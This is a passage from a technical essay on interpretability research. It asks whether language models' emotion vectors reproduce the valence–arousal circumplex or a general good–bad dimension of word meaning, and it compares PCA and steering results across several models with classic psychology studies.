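- No rotation of the axes is privileged. Turning them by 45° gives one axis from excitement to depression and another from distress to contentment, and these describe the same circle equally well. *There is no happiness in positive affect* accordingly treats Russell's model and a later version rotated by 45° as complementary.

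The last prediction is awkward for anyone who wants to explain why valence leads. Suppose N emotions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius r. Their variance along a line at angle φ is

(r² / N) Σ cos²(θᵢ − φ) = r² / 2

for every φ. PC1 and PC2 would then be equally large, and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes. For valence to come out clearly ahead, the words have to crowd toward the pleasant and unpleasant ends, or the circle has to be stretched along valence into an ellipse. Uneven crowding is compatible with a strict circumplex, but stretching isn't.

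People often use "circumplex" for the looser claim that valence and arousal are the two leading dimensions. The two claims predict different things.

| | Strict circumplex | Valence and arousal lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other dimensions | Unnecessary | May hold most of the variance |
| Distance from the center | Similar for all emotions | Can vary freely |
| Shape | A full circle | Any shape, such as a filled cloud or a V |
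| Opposites | 180° apart | No requirement |
| Axes | Any rotation works equally well | The leading two must match valence and arousal |

### What the researchers claim

Sofroniew and colleagues make the looser claim. They found that PC1 aligned with human valence ratings and PC2 with arousal ratings, "thus coarsely reproducing the 'affective circumplex'". "Coarsely" is accurate because two correlations with ratings give little information about distances or angles. They meant the result only as a "sanity check", so it would be unfair to treat it as their theory of how models organize emotion.

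Hollowell concludes that Gemma 2 27B "recovers the affective circumplex". He plotted the emotions on the first two components and found familiar words in each quarter. "Outraged" and "nervous" were unpleasant and activated; "playful" and "excited" were pleasant and activated; "loving" and "hopeful" were pleasant and calm; and "depressed" and "sullen" were unpleasant and calm. Oddly, "tormented" was also in the unpleasant, calm quarter. The plot is encouraging, but the same words could fall in the same quarters if the points formed a filled cloud rather than a ring.

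He was testing the looser claim, since he would have counted it as a failure if the leading components were a rotated blend of valence and arousal. A strict circumplex allows any rotation, so an axis from excitement to depression would have fit it equally well. He found almost no blending, which supports the looser claim. But he did not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a separate second axis only with the full word list and in later layers. With one dimension in doubt, it is hard to argue that the model recovered a two-dimensional circle.

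*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* makes the boldest claim, reporting "circular geometry" in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Its axes come from the regression described earlier, fitted to each model's own ratings of 27 emotion words. The emotion vectors form a rough ring on those axes, but axes fitted to ratings can't show that valence and arousal would have emerged without that fitting. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, but points out that the method didn't guarantee a circle, because the ratings were of single words and the vectors came from whole passages.

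### Why a model might learn the circle

The argument for a recovered circumplex has four premises:

1. Predicting what people write requires keeping track of what they feel.
2. People's emotion concepts are organized by valence and arousal, so a model that tracks feelings will tend to organize them in the same way.
3. The two axes appear in models without anyone supplying ratings.
4. The axes recur across different families of models.

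Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model should predict text better if it represents the emotional states of the people in it, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Their experiments suggest that Claude represents these states. In 16 scenarios, they described two people with different emotions, then referred back to both. At each reference back, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, even though the reference contained no emotion word.

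Another of their experiments fits the premise less well. In it, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers. The user isn't terrified, so the researchers interpret the activation as the model's assessment of the situation. Claude evidently represents more than the writer's feelings here, and representing the danger would help it predict text even if nobody in the text were afraid.

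A model could in principle track feelings with 171 unrelated emotion vectors, so their arrangement in a circle needs its own explanation. Russell suggested that the circle arises from overlap between fuzzy categories. "Happy" overlaps with "excited", "excited" with "aroused", and so on around the circle. Words that overlap in meaning also appear in similar situations and are followed by similar text, so a model could plausibly give them similar vectors and reproduce the circle found in people's concepts. But overlap between neighbors explains only the order of the emotions, not why valence would outrank arousal.

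The premise that axes emerge without ratings is well supported for valence, because PCA finds its components before anyone compares them with ratings. People still had some influence on the outcome by choosing the emotion words that Claude wrote stories about, but much less than if they had labeled the emotions as pleasant or unpleasant for the analysis.

### A study guided by emotion labels

A year before the study of Claude, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded, in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, that valence and arousal underpin models' "emotion spaces". They examined Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B in English and Chinese. Their results are weaker evidence about the leading axis than they seem, though the very different method makes them look independent.

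The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. For each of 26 emotions, they collected words that people associate with it, then kept up to ten whose features best matched those of the emotion's name. The emotion space included every feature active for at least one of these words. For English words in Gemma, that was 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or about half, so the space is hardly specific to emotion.

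Wu and colleagues then compressed the features for 9,215 English words and 6,780 Chinese words into three dimensions. They used CEBRA-Behaviour, a neural network method that can use labels, and gave it each word's emotion category. Training therefore favored layouts that grouped words by category and kept the categories apart. The studies of Claude and Gemma 2 27B used PCA, which doesn't use labels.

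All three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal, but significance was easy to reach. With ratings for 7,178 English words, a correlation of about 0.05 would pass the study's test. The method also groups words by emotion, so they aren't thousands of independent observations. Even 26 clusters placed at random could easily produce larger correlations, because the words in the "joy" cluster are mostly pleasant and those in the "fear" cluster mostly unpleasant. If every dimension correlates with both ratings, it's also unclear that any of them is a valence axis.

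The labels marked joy and excitement as different categories but didn't indicate that both were pleasant, so the tendency of pleasant categories to end up near each other probably came from the models' features. The result therefore has some value as evidence, but it is weaker than evidence from an unguided analysis, and it can't show that valence is the largest source of variation.

A separate test in the same study gives stronger evidence of what the models contain. The researchers trained a predictor on features and human ratings for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features in both languages' emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the entire feature dictionary did, and better than features outside both spaces. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Some of the information about valence and arousal is therefore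 common to the two languages, as one would expect if the models had learned shared human concepts. Valence was easier to predict than arousal throughout.

### Agreement between models

If the circle comes from human concepts, it should appear in any capable model trained on enough human writing. Jeong makes a comparable argument about 21 emotions, whose similarities to one another were much the same in five model families. On this view, a stable arrangement is a sign that models learn it by predicting text, whatever further training a company adds.

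Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended his earlier work to six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In all six, PC1 correlated with valence at 0.71 to 0.78, and PC2 correlated less strongly with arousal. To test whether one model's arrangement of emotions could predict another's, he fitted a linear map between their vectors using four-fifths of the emotions, then applied it to the rest. In all 15 pairs of models, the typical predicted vector was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170.

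These six models are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence of anything universal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* ran a similar test on models from different developers, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. Before mapping, vectors for the same emotion in the two models were nearly at right angles, as expected when each model has its own coordinates. A map fitted to five emotions then predicted the sixth with an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with about zero for random controls. A map fitted instead to activations for emotionally neutral faces reached an average of 0.70 for one photograph collection, so the models' coordinates can be matched fairly well without emotion vectors.

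Successful mapping shows that two models relate emotions to one another in similar ways, but those relations could form a circle, an ellipse or a set of clusters. Hollowell repeated his test with static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed their context. The maps again matched every held-out emotion correctly, in both directions for all 15 pairs. Much of what these models share about emotions may therefore come from which words tend to appear in stories about each emotion, rather than from understanding the stories.

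## The case for general good–bad meaning

People sort almost everything into good and bad, not only emotions. On the rival reading, PC1 is evaluation, the general good–bad dimension of word meaning, and it looks specific to emotions only because the researchers analyzed only emotions. Suppose a model places "delicious", "honest" and "joyful" toward one end of a line and "rotten", "cruel" and "miserable" toward the other. An analysis of only the emotion words will find a pleasant-to-unpleasant axis, even if the model has no separate way of representing emotions.

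If the valence axis reflects general good–bad meaning, the difference between good and bad should stand out even among words unrelated to emotion, and in systems too simple to follow what a character feels. Part of the axis should also be present in a language model before it processes any context.

### Osgood's three factors

In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) tried to measure what words mean to people using a method called the semantic differential. People place a concept on a seven-step scale between two opposite adjectives, such as "rough" and "smooth".

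To choose adjectives for their rating scales, the researchers read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each, such as "green" for "tree". "Good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any other adjective, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative. The researchers turned the common adjectives into scales and added a few sensory ones, such as fragrant–foul, making 50 in all. Then 100 students rated 20 varied concepts, including "boulder", "sin", "symphony" and "tornado", on every scale.

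The researchers analyzed the ratings with factor analysis, a method related to PCA, used to find a few underlying dimensions that explain why some scales rise and fall together. They found three clear factors and a very small fourth one that they could not interpret.

| Factor | Typical scales | Share of all variance | Share of the variance explained by the factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | good–bad, beautiful–ugly, honest–dishonest | 33.8% | 68.6% |
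| Potency | strong–weak, large–small, heavy–light | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive, sharp–dull | 6.2% | 12.7% |

The students barely distinguished pleasant from good. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. Good–bad had a loading of 0.88 on evaluation, pleasant–unpleasant had 0.82, and happy–sad had at least 0.75. Even calm–agitated, which sounds like a scale of arousal, had a loading of 0.61 on evaluation and only −0.36 on activity.

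Evaluation's large lead comes partly from the choice of scales. If nearly half the common adjectives are evaluative, a set of scales built from common adjectives will have a large evaluative factor. Osgood and colleagues recognized this and ran another study with adjectives from Roget's Thesaurus, reducing 289 pairs of opposites to 76. Evaluation was again the largest factor, but by a smaller margin. In one version of the analysis, it accounted for 38% of the variance explained by the factors and potency for 16.5%, so evaluation's share was a little over twice potency's, down from more than four times.

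They also ran a version without concepts, in which forty students saw only pairs of adjectives and decided, for example, whether "sharp" goes better with "relaxed" or "tense". The loadings on evaluation correlated at 0.97 with those from the first study, compared with 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency. The researchers had rotated the new factors to match the old ones as closely as possible, which inflates all three correlations, but evaluation still replicated much better than the other two.

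This history weakens one argument for the circumplex. The Russell–Mehrabian norms grew out of Osgood's work, and their raters also placed emotion words between pairs of opposites. If pleasantness and goodness are nearly the same in such ratings, a PC1 that tracks evaluation will correlate with valence just as well as one that tracks feelings.

### Word vectors from before language models

Older language software gave each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. These systems couldn't represent the events in a story, so any valence axis in them must come from patterns of word use.

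Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, examined word2vec, a set of word vectors that Google had trained on news articles. They ran PCA on the vectors for 12,344 English words and compared the components with human ratings and simple properties such as word length. They labeled a component with a rating or property only if the two were more strongly related to each other than to anything else in the comparison.

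| Component | Label | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 | Word frequency | 0.42 |
| PC2 | Concreteness | 0.64 |
| PC4 | Specificity of meaning | 0.43 |
| PC5 | Valence | 0.50 |
| PC7 | Dominance | 0.38 |

PC3 and PC6 did not meet the requirements for any label, though PC3 seemed to separate actions from people's occupations, and PC6 separated food from everything else. No component qualified as arousal. The closest was PC2, at 0.27, but it was much more strongly related to concreteness.

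Hollis and Westbury took these results as support for Osgood, since two of the first seven components concern affect. But the results fit the rival reading less well, because valence should have come first if good and bad were the main way words differ, and it came fifth.

The best answer is that emotion words differ from one another in fewer ways than words in general do. "Guilty" and "grateful", for example, differ far less in concreteness than "compressor" and "pathetic", and no emotion word names a food or an occupation. Without those differences, valence could plausibly move from fifth place to first without any mechanism specific to emotion. Hollis and Westbury didn't test this, but a PCA of the same vectors, restricted to the 171 emotion words, would be easy to run.

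Their results also show that the vectors represent valence better than arousal. Principal components are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with a rating can be added. The first eight components together account for about 43% of the variance in valence ratings and 12% of the variance in arousal ratings. Noise in the arousal ratings explains some of the gap. When the researchers who collected the ratings split their raters into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.91 for valence and 0.69 for arousal.

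Other work on word vectors supports the same conclusion. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) grouped words by their word2vec similarities and found that valence dominated the grouping. Arousal was absent, which surprised the researchers. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted regressions to GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. The fit for valence reached a correlation of 0.73 with 18 predictors, while the fit for arousal reached only 0.58 with 80.

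Most of the words at the two ends of the GloVe valence direction describe good and bad things, not feelings. The negative end had one cluster about crime and threat ("accusations", "criminal", "violent") and another about moral condemnation ("heinous", "vile"). The positive end had words for aesthetic excellence, such as "exquisite", and words for celebration.

A map of general vocabulary can also have good–bad as its first axis and something like arousal as its second. *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* (2010) maps English words along components, the first running from good to bad and the second from calming to exciting. "Serenity", for example, scores 0.59 toward good and 1.08 toward calm. Finding valence first and arousal second among emotion vectors therefore isn't enough to favor the circumplex over general good–bad meaning.

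### Sentiment inside language models

Fixed word vectors don't capture whether a whole passage is positive. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that a language model can learn this without labels. They trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, only to predict the next byte of product reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and changing that unit's value changed the sentiment of the text the model generated.

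The "sentiment neuron" shows that training a model only to predict text can be enough to produce a good–bad variable that the model uses. But that model was trained on product reviews, which are an unusually favorable case. Whether the customer liked the product affects nearly every sentence of a review, so few things are more useful for the model to track.

Modern language models, which learn from much more varied text, also represent sentiment simply. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found one direction in the activations that captures most of the difference between positive and negative text across a range of tasks. Deleting it at every token cut a model's accuracy at classifying movie-review sentences from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Deleting it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%. Commas have no sentiment of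 their own, so the model must have been using them to store a summary of the preceding words.

A good–bad direction that summarizes passages supports the rival reading. Emotion vectors are averages over whole stories, and stories about misery presumably contain more negative passages than stories about joy. If the model keeps a running summary of how good or bad things are, that summary will differ between the averages for "miserable" and "joyful" even if the model represents nobody's feelings. But Tigges and colleagues looked for a direction that separates positive from negative text, so their finding can't show that sentiment is the largest difference between texts. Only a direct comparison can show how closely their direction matches the emotion vectors' PC1.

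A single direction may not fully capture how models represent sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively, while varying how the language is used. It treats the remaining differences between pairs as possible structure in the representation, although earlier work might have dismissed them as noise.

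### Ordinary words in people and models

The most direct test of the rival interpretation would be to repeat Osgood's study on a language model. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) came close to doing this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, and compared the model with human ratings of the same words.

The ratings came from an online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey reused 360 words and 20 scales from a 1958 study in Osgood's tradition and added 16 scales for social attributes, such as free–unfree. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, leaving 32. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The words were of all kinds, including "army", "city" and "piano".

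The researchers then built the same table of ratings from inside four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B. It took three steps:

1. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations at one layer. For the two Llama models, this was layer 8 and layer 40, about 30% and 50% of the way through.
2. They built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites. For good–bad, the pairs included "good" and "bad" and "great" and "terrible". They subtracted the vector for the second word in each pair from the vector for the first and averaged the ten differences.
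3. They measured how far each of the 360 words lies along each of the 32 directions.

In the Llama models, these positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, from a little over 0.3 to more than 0.8. When people's ratings on two scales rose and fell together, the model's directions for those scales also tended to point the same way.

PCA on the human ratings and on the models' directions gave the same first component, evaluation. The second and third components matched less well when compared individually. Together, though, the first three components covered much the same space in models as in people, so the models seem to contain something like potency and activity, mixed in different proportions. This test of shared space makes agreement easier to find, because it searches for the combinations of components that match best.

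The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the 3B Llama model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If the directions had been at right angles, any three components would have accounted for about 9%. The directions overlapped even though both models had thousands of dimensions, enough to keep the 32 scales almost entirely separate.

This overlap affects what the models write. The researchers pushed a word's activations along one direction, then had the model rate the word on a different scale. For example, pushing "piano" toward beautiful should make a model more likely to call it soft. The size of these side effects varied with the angle between the two directions. They were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general.

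Studies of emotion show the same asymmetry. They consistently find valence on PC1, but the evidence for the second axis is weaker. If models are copying the circumplex, whose two axes are equal, it's unclear why they would copy one more faithfully than the other. The asymmetry is easier to explain if the first axis is general good–bad meaning, because evaluation was also by far the largest and most reproducible of Osgood's factors.

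However, Kozlowski and Boutyline ran their PCA on 32 scales that people had chosen, many of which are partly about good and bad. They didn't run it on the 360 word vectors themselves, which would have been closer to the PCAs on emotion vectors. When Hollis and Westbury ran that kind of analysis on word2vec, valence came fifth. So the evidence is strong that evaluation is the main thing descriptive scales have in common, in people and in models, but much weaker that it is the main difference between words.

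### Good and bad in the static embeddings

Those activations come from partway through each model, after a good deal of processing. An earlier study by the same group, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), used static embeddings, which no layer has processed. It applied nearly the same method to Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using 301 of the words and 28 scales from the same survey.

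Good–bad had the highest loading on the first component in all three. The second component was what the researchers call "vibrancy" rather than potency, and it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The third roughly matched activity. Together, the three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with the roughly 11% expected if the scales had been unrelated.

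The overlap between scales also seems to be meaningful. When Kozlowski and colleagues used a transformation to remove much of it, the words' positions matched the human ratings about 20% less well. A model that kept "kind" and "beautiful" strictly apart would apparently represent how people use these words less accurately.

### The emotion axis before any layer has run

That study looked up single words. Hollowell applied the idea to emotion vectors in a version of his experiment where Gemma 2 27B does no processing. He looked up the static embedding of every token in his stories and built the emotion vectors from these embeddings in the same way as before. He also recomputed the neutral components from the embeddings of the neutral dialogues.

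The resulting vectors depend only on which tokens the stories contain, not on their order, so "she laughed while he cried" and "he laughed while she cried" give the same average. None of the stories that Hollowell checked by hand named its emotion, so whatever the baseline detects comes from words other than the emotion words, such as those for gestures, objects and events common in stories about fear.

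| | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PC1's correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| The same, squared | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| PC1's variance share | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of all variance that valence accounts for through PC1 | 5% | 14% |
| Match with the arrangement of emotions at layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

Vocabulary alone can produce a leading component (PC1) that follows valence fairly well. Valence accounts for 23% of the variation along PC1 before the model has computed anything, compared with 52% at layer 31. By this measure, a little under half of the eventual link with valence comes from vocabulary.

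Both correlations are based on the same 45 rated words, so the split is rough. A 95% interval for the 0.48 correlation is about 0.22 to 0.68. The split also depends on whether the neutral components are removed. With them left in, the correlations are 0.38 and 0.68, with squares of 0.14 and 0.46, so the embeddings supply just under a third. Some valence information may also lie on components other than PC1, at either stage.

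The overall arrangement of the emotions changes much less. Hollowell compared the similarity of every pair of emotions in the embeddings with its similarity at layer 31, and the two sets matched at 0.88. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the embeddings, nearly as high as at layer 31. Arousal was the exception, and barely showed on the second component until much later layers.

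For nearly half the network, PC1 correlates with valence no more strongly than it does in the static embeddings. The correlation then rises sharply, averaging 0.69 over layers 22 to 26.

### What an origin in vocabulary can show

The baseline is the best single piece of evidence for the rival reading, but it doesn't show what PC1 represents at layer 31. A face-recognition system starts from pixel brightness, but its later layers still represent faces. Similarly, a model that tracks feelings has to infer them from words, and positive and negative words are among the best clues. We'd therefore expect an early valence axis on either reading.

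Changes around layer 23 give the circumplex view some support. Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector points toward the emotion's own name by ranking all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The typical emotion's name ranked about 23,700th at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23. The stories don't contain these names, so the model seems to identify which emotion a story conveys at about the same depth where PC1 starts to follow valence more closely. Early layers tend to do badly on this kind of test whatever they represent, but that wouldn't explain why the two changes coincide.

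A model that understands a story better would also be better at judging good and bad in general. "The pain had finally gone" contains a bad word but describes a good outcome, and a model has to combine the words to see that. Doing so would raise both its estimate of how the character feels and its estimate of how well things are going. The two agree in most stories, so telling them apart requires a story where they differ, such as one in which a villain delights in a massacre.

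## Whether arousal is a stable second axis

If PC1 is simply a good–bad dimension, there is no reason for PC2 to follow arousal. Excitement and calm are both good, and panic and despair are both bad, so sorting emotions by goodness separates neither pair. A stable arousal axis would therefore show that the models represent more about emotions than whether they are good or bad. The circumplex treats arousal as equal to valence, so if the axis is unstable, half of the circumplex is in doubt.

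Even if arousal were a stable second axis, that wouldn't prove Russell right, because maps of general vocabulary can also have something like arousal as their second axis. The test can therefore count more heavily against the circumplex than against its rival.

### Arousal on the second component

In Claude, PC2 correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.66 over the 45 rated words. "Enthusiastic" and "outraged" are toward one end of PC2, and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" are toward the other. But Sofroniew and colleagues note that, depending on the layer, arousal occupies a mix of PC2 and PC3.

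The figure for Gemma 2 27B is almost the same, at 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80). Hollowell also checked whether each component followed one rating or a blend of both. PC1 correlates with arousal at only −0.13, and PC2 correlates with valence at −0.02. If the axes had been rotated by 45°, each component would have correlated about equally with both ratings.

The Gemma 2 result doesn't depend on the old ratings. PC2 correlates with NRC-VAD arousal at 0.64 over 161 emotions, and at 0.50 with a third set of ratings that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013. Noise in the NRC-VAD ratings can't explain why 0.64 isn't higher, because arousal scores from two random halves of its raters correlated at 0.98.

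Other models and materials give weaker or more scattered results.

| Model | Emotions | Texts or images | Correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | Stories by Claude | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | Stories by Claude | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | Stories by Apertus | 0.21 at best layer |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B | 0.45 at best layer |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by Apertus | 0.20 at best layer |
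| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Stories by Gemma-4-E4B | 0.43 at best layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | Reddit comments | 0.54 for best single component |
| Three vision-language models | 6 | Three story sets, four image sets | 0.58 (median of 21) |

All the rows except Llama's refer to PC2. In every row, the correlation is lower than the matching one for valence.

### The effect of the story writer

In Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, PC2's correlation with arousal depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, it never exceeds 0.21 in either model, which is not far above what chance could produce when the highest value is picked from 31 or 40 layers. With Gemma's stories, it reaches more than twice that figure in both models.

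Gemma's stories help both models, so the reason can't be that each model does best with its own writing. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but leaves this for later work to check. Both collections have only nine stories per emotion, which makes the vectors noisy but can't easily explain the difference between the collections.

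The two axes also tend to be strongest at different depths. When Gemma-4-E4B reads its own stories, PC1's correlation with valence peaks at 0.83 at layer 16, where PC2's correlation with arousal is only 0.17. By layer 36, where PC2's correlation with arousal peaks at 0.43, PC1's correlation with valence has dropped to 0.12. Both axes appear together in a few early layers, but not consistently. The correlations are 0.67 for valence and 0.41 for arousal at layer 4, and 0.63 and 0.36 at layer 7, but the arousal correlation is at most 0.05 at layers 5 and 6.

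When Apertus-8B reads Gemma's stories, it shows both the valence and arousal axes more steadily from layer 23 to layer 30. Over those layers, PC1's correlation with valence stays near 0.75, and PC2's correlation with arousal is between 0.34 and 0.45. The arousal correlation is 0.06 at layer 22 and 0.09 at layer 31, while the valence correlation barely changes at either layer.

### Six emotions, seven sources

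In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, PC2's correlation with arousal ranges from 0.03 to 0.94, with a median of 0.58. With only six points, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. If PC2 were unrelated to arousal, the median size of the correlation would still be about 0.35. Four of the 21 sets exceed 0.8 for arousal, compared with 14 for valence.

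The next table gives each source's range across the three models. The last column uses only items whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly, a check the study ran on five of the seven sources.

| Source | All items | Correctly identified items only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAF-DB faces | 0.85–0.94 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.78–0.81 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Generated scenes | 0.64–0.79 | – |
| Stories by Gemini | 0.51–0.58 | 0.70–0.71 |
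| AffectNet faces | 0.03–0.64 | 0.41–0.88 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.25–0.30 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Generated portraits | 0.10–0.45 | – |

The best source for arousal is RAF-DB, which was the worst source for valence. Removing unclear items raises the low figures and lowers the high ones, as we would expect if chance had produced many of the extremes.

On AffectNet, the PC2 positions in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 correlate at −0.92. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two models have nearly the same second axis. But that axis correlates with arousal at only 0.23 in one model and 0.03 in the other, so a second axis shared between models need not be arousal.

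### Fitting an arousal axis to ratings

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* derives its emotion vectors from ordinary human writing rather than stories by a language model. Its texts come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The researchers kept comments with exactly one label and recorded each comment's activation at its last token. For each emotion, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

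In Llama 3.1 8B, a single component, PC1, correlates with valence at up to 0.89. For arousal, no single component does better than 0.54. The researchers then searched for a weighted combination of components that fits the ratings, using ridge regression. If zᵢ lists emotion i's positions on the first k components and yᵢ is its rating minus the average rating, the method chooses the weights β that minimize

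Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ·β)² + λ‖β‖²

The first part measures how far the combination falls from the ratings. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. The weights define a new direction in the model's activations, which the researchers call the arousal axis.

The correlation with arousal then rises to 0.87 in Llama, 0.79 in Qwen3-8B and 0.81 in Qwen3-14B. Those figures use each model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. With human ratings from NRC-VAD, the correlations are 0.95, 0.83 and 0.87.

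As with valence, a good fit doesn't show that arousal is one of the main differences between the vectors, because the regression can put a large weight on a component that explains very little of the variance.

The correlation of 0.87 may not even show that the vectors contain information about arousal. Given enough components, a regression can fit 27 ratings by chance. Without the penalty, k components unrelated to arousal would on average account for k/26 of the variance in the ratings. Five would produce a correlation of about 0.44, ten about 0.62 and twenty about 0.88. The penalty lowers these figures, but the paper gives neither the number of components nor a test on emotions left out of the fit, so we can't tell how much of the 0.87 is due to chance.

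The list of emotions makes the problem worse because it includes almost no calm ones. Llama rated only two of the 27 below zero for arousal, sadness at −0.60 and disappointment at −0.47. A direction that only separated those two from the other 25 would correlate with Llama's ratings at 0.79. Such a direction could represent low spirits without distinguishing joy from contentment.

### Testing the fitted axes on other words

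The same study includes a much better test, which used the axes fitted to 27 emotions to score 44,728 words from the NRC-VAD lexicon. Nearly all of these words had played no part in the fit. At the best layers, the valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that the axes explain about 50% of the variance in the valence ratings and 5% in the arousal ratings.

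The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on a situation, which a word on its own doesn't provide. But the human raters also saw the words on their own and agreed closely about arousal, so a single word evidently gives people enough information to judge it. It seems more likely that the fitted arousal axis is partly specific to those 27 emotions, or that the model represents arousal in emotional comments and in single words along different directions.

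I think this result distinguishes between the two readings more clearly than any other in the study. The valence axis, learned from emotional comments, predicts how people rate the valence of general vocabulary, most of which doesn't name emotions. We would expect this if the axis is partly a general good–bad dimension. The arousal axis generalizes very little to this vocabulary.

### Steering the tone of text

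The researchers then steered Llama by pushing its activations in 12 directions around the plane of the two axes. While steered, it responded to 130 prompts with no explicit emotional language, such as "Describe someone opening a letter." A separate model, VAD-BERT, scored the responses for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Strong steering changed the scores as follows:

| Push toward | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
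| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

The valence axis works about equally well in both directions. The arousal axis raises arousal much more than it lowers it, and pushing toward pleasant raises arousal as much as pushing toward activated. The paper attributes this to people's known tendency to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

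Another possibility is that strong steering in any direction makes text look agitated. In other experiments on Llama at the highest strength, 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering fell outside the model's normal range, as did at least 84% under steering toward unpleasantness. The paper reports random-direction controls for those experiments, but not for its tests of tone. However, disruption alone wouldn't explain why steering toward calm lowers arousal, or why steering along the arousal axis barely changes valence. The axis probably controls something like intensity, at least when steering increases it.

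This shows that a model can use a direction related to arousal when it writes. The direction still may not capture the second most important difference between emotions, since researchers can steer with many directions that explain little variance.

### Reducing the number of emotions

Hollowell's result of 0.67 and the Llama result of 0.54 seem to conflict on whether one component can capture arousal. Hollowell argues that most of the conflict comes from the number of emotions. He drew random sets of 27 from his 171 emotions and repeated the PCA on each. The median correlation between PC2 and arousal was 0.43, down from 0.67 with all 171 emotions, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. In about two-thirds of the sets, arousal was no longer mainly on PC2.

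He also ruled out two other explanations. Skipping neutral-component removal lowered the full-set correlation only to 0.62, and switching to NRC-VAD, the lexicon used with Llama, lowered it only to 0.64. When he combined several components to fit the ratings, as in the Llama study, the correlation rose to 0.89, so one model can produce both sets of results.

This shows that a small set of emotions is enough to hide an arousal axis, but the size of the set may not be the only reason Llama lacks one. Hollowell's random sets usually include some calm emotions, such as "serene" or "sleepy", while GoEmotions has few. The Llama vectors also come from the last token of short comments, while Hollowell's are averaged over stories. A direct test would be to build vectors for all 171 emotions in Llama.

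Arousal also moved off PC2 when Hollowell ran the PCA on only the 45 words with Russell–Mehrabian ratings, so the problem isn't confined to very small sets. His main figure of 0.67 comes from running the PCA on all 171 emotions and then selecting the 45.

### Changes with depth

Arousal also moves around between layers of Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell held one sign convention across all layers before comparing them.

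| Layer | PC2's correlation with arousal |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.28 |
| 16 | 0.44 |
| 17 | 0.47 |
| 25 | −0.38 |
| 26 | −0.41 |
| 31 | 0.67 |
| 38 | 0.74 |

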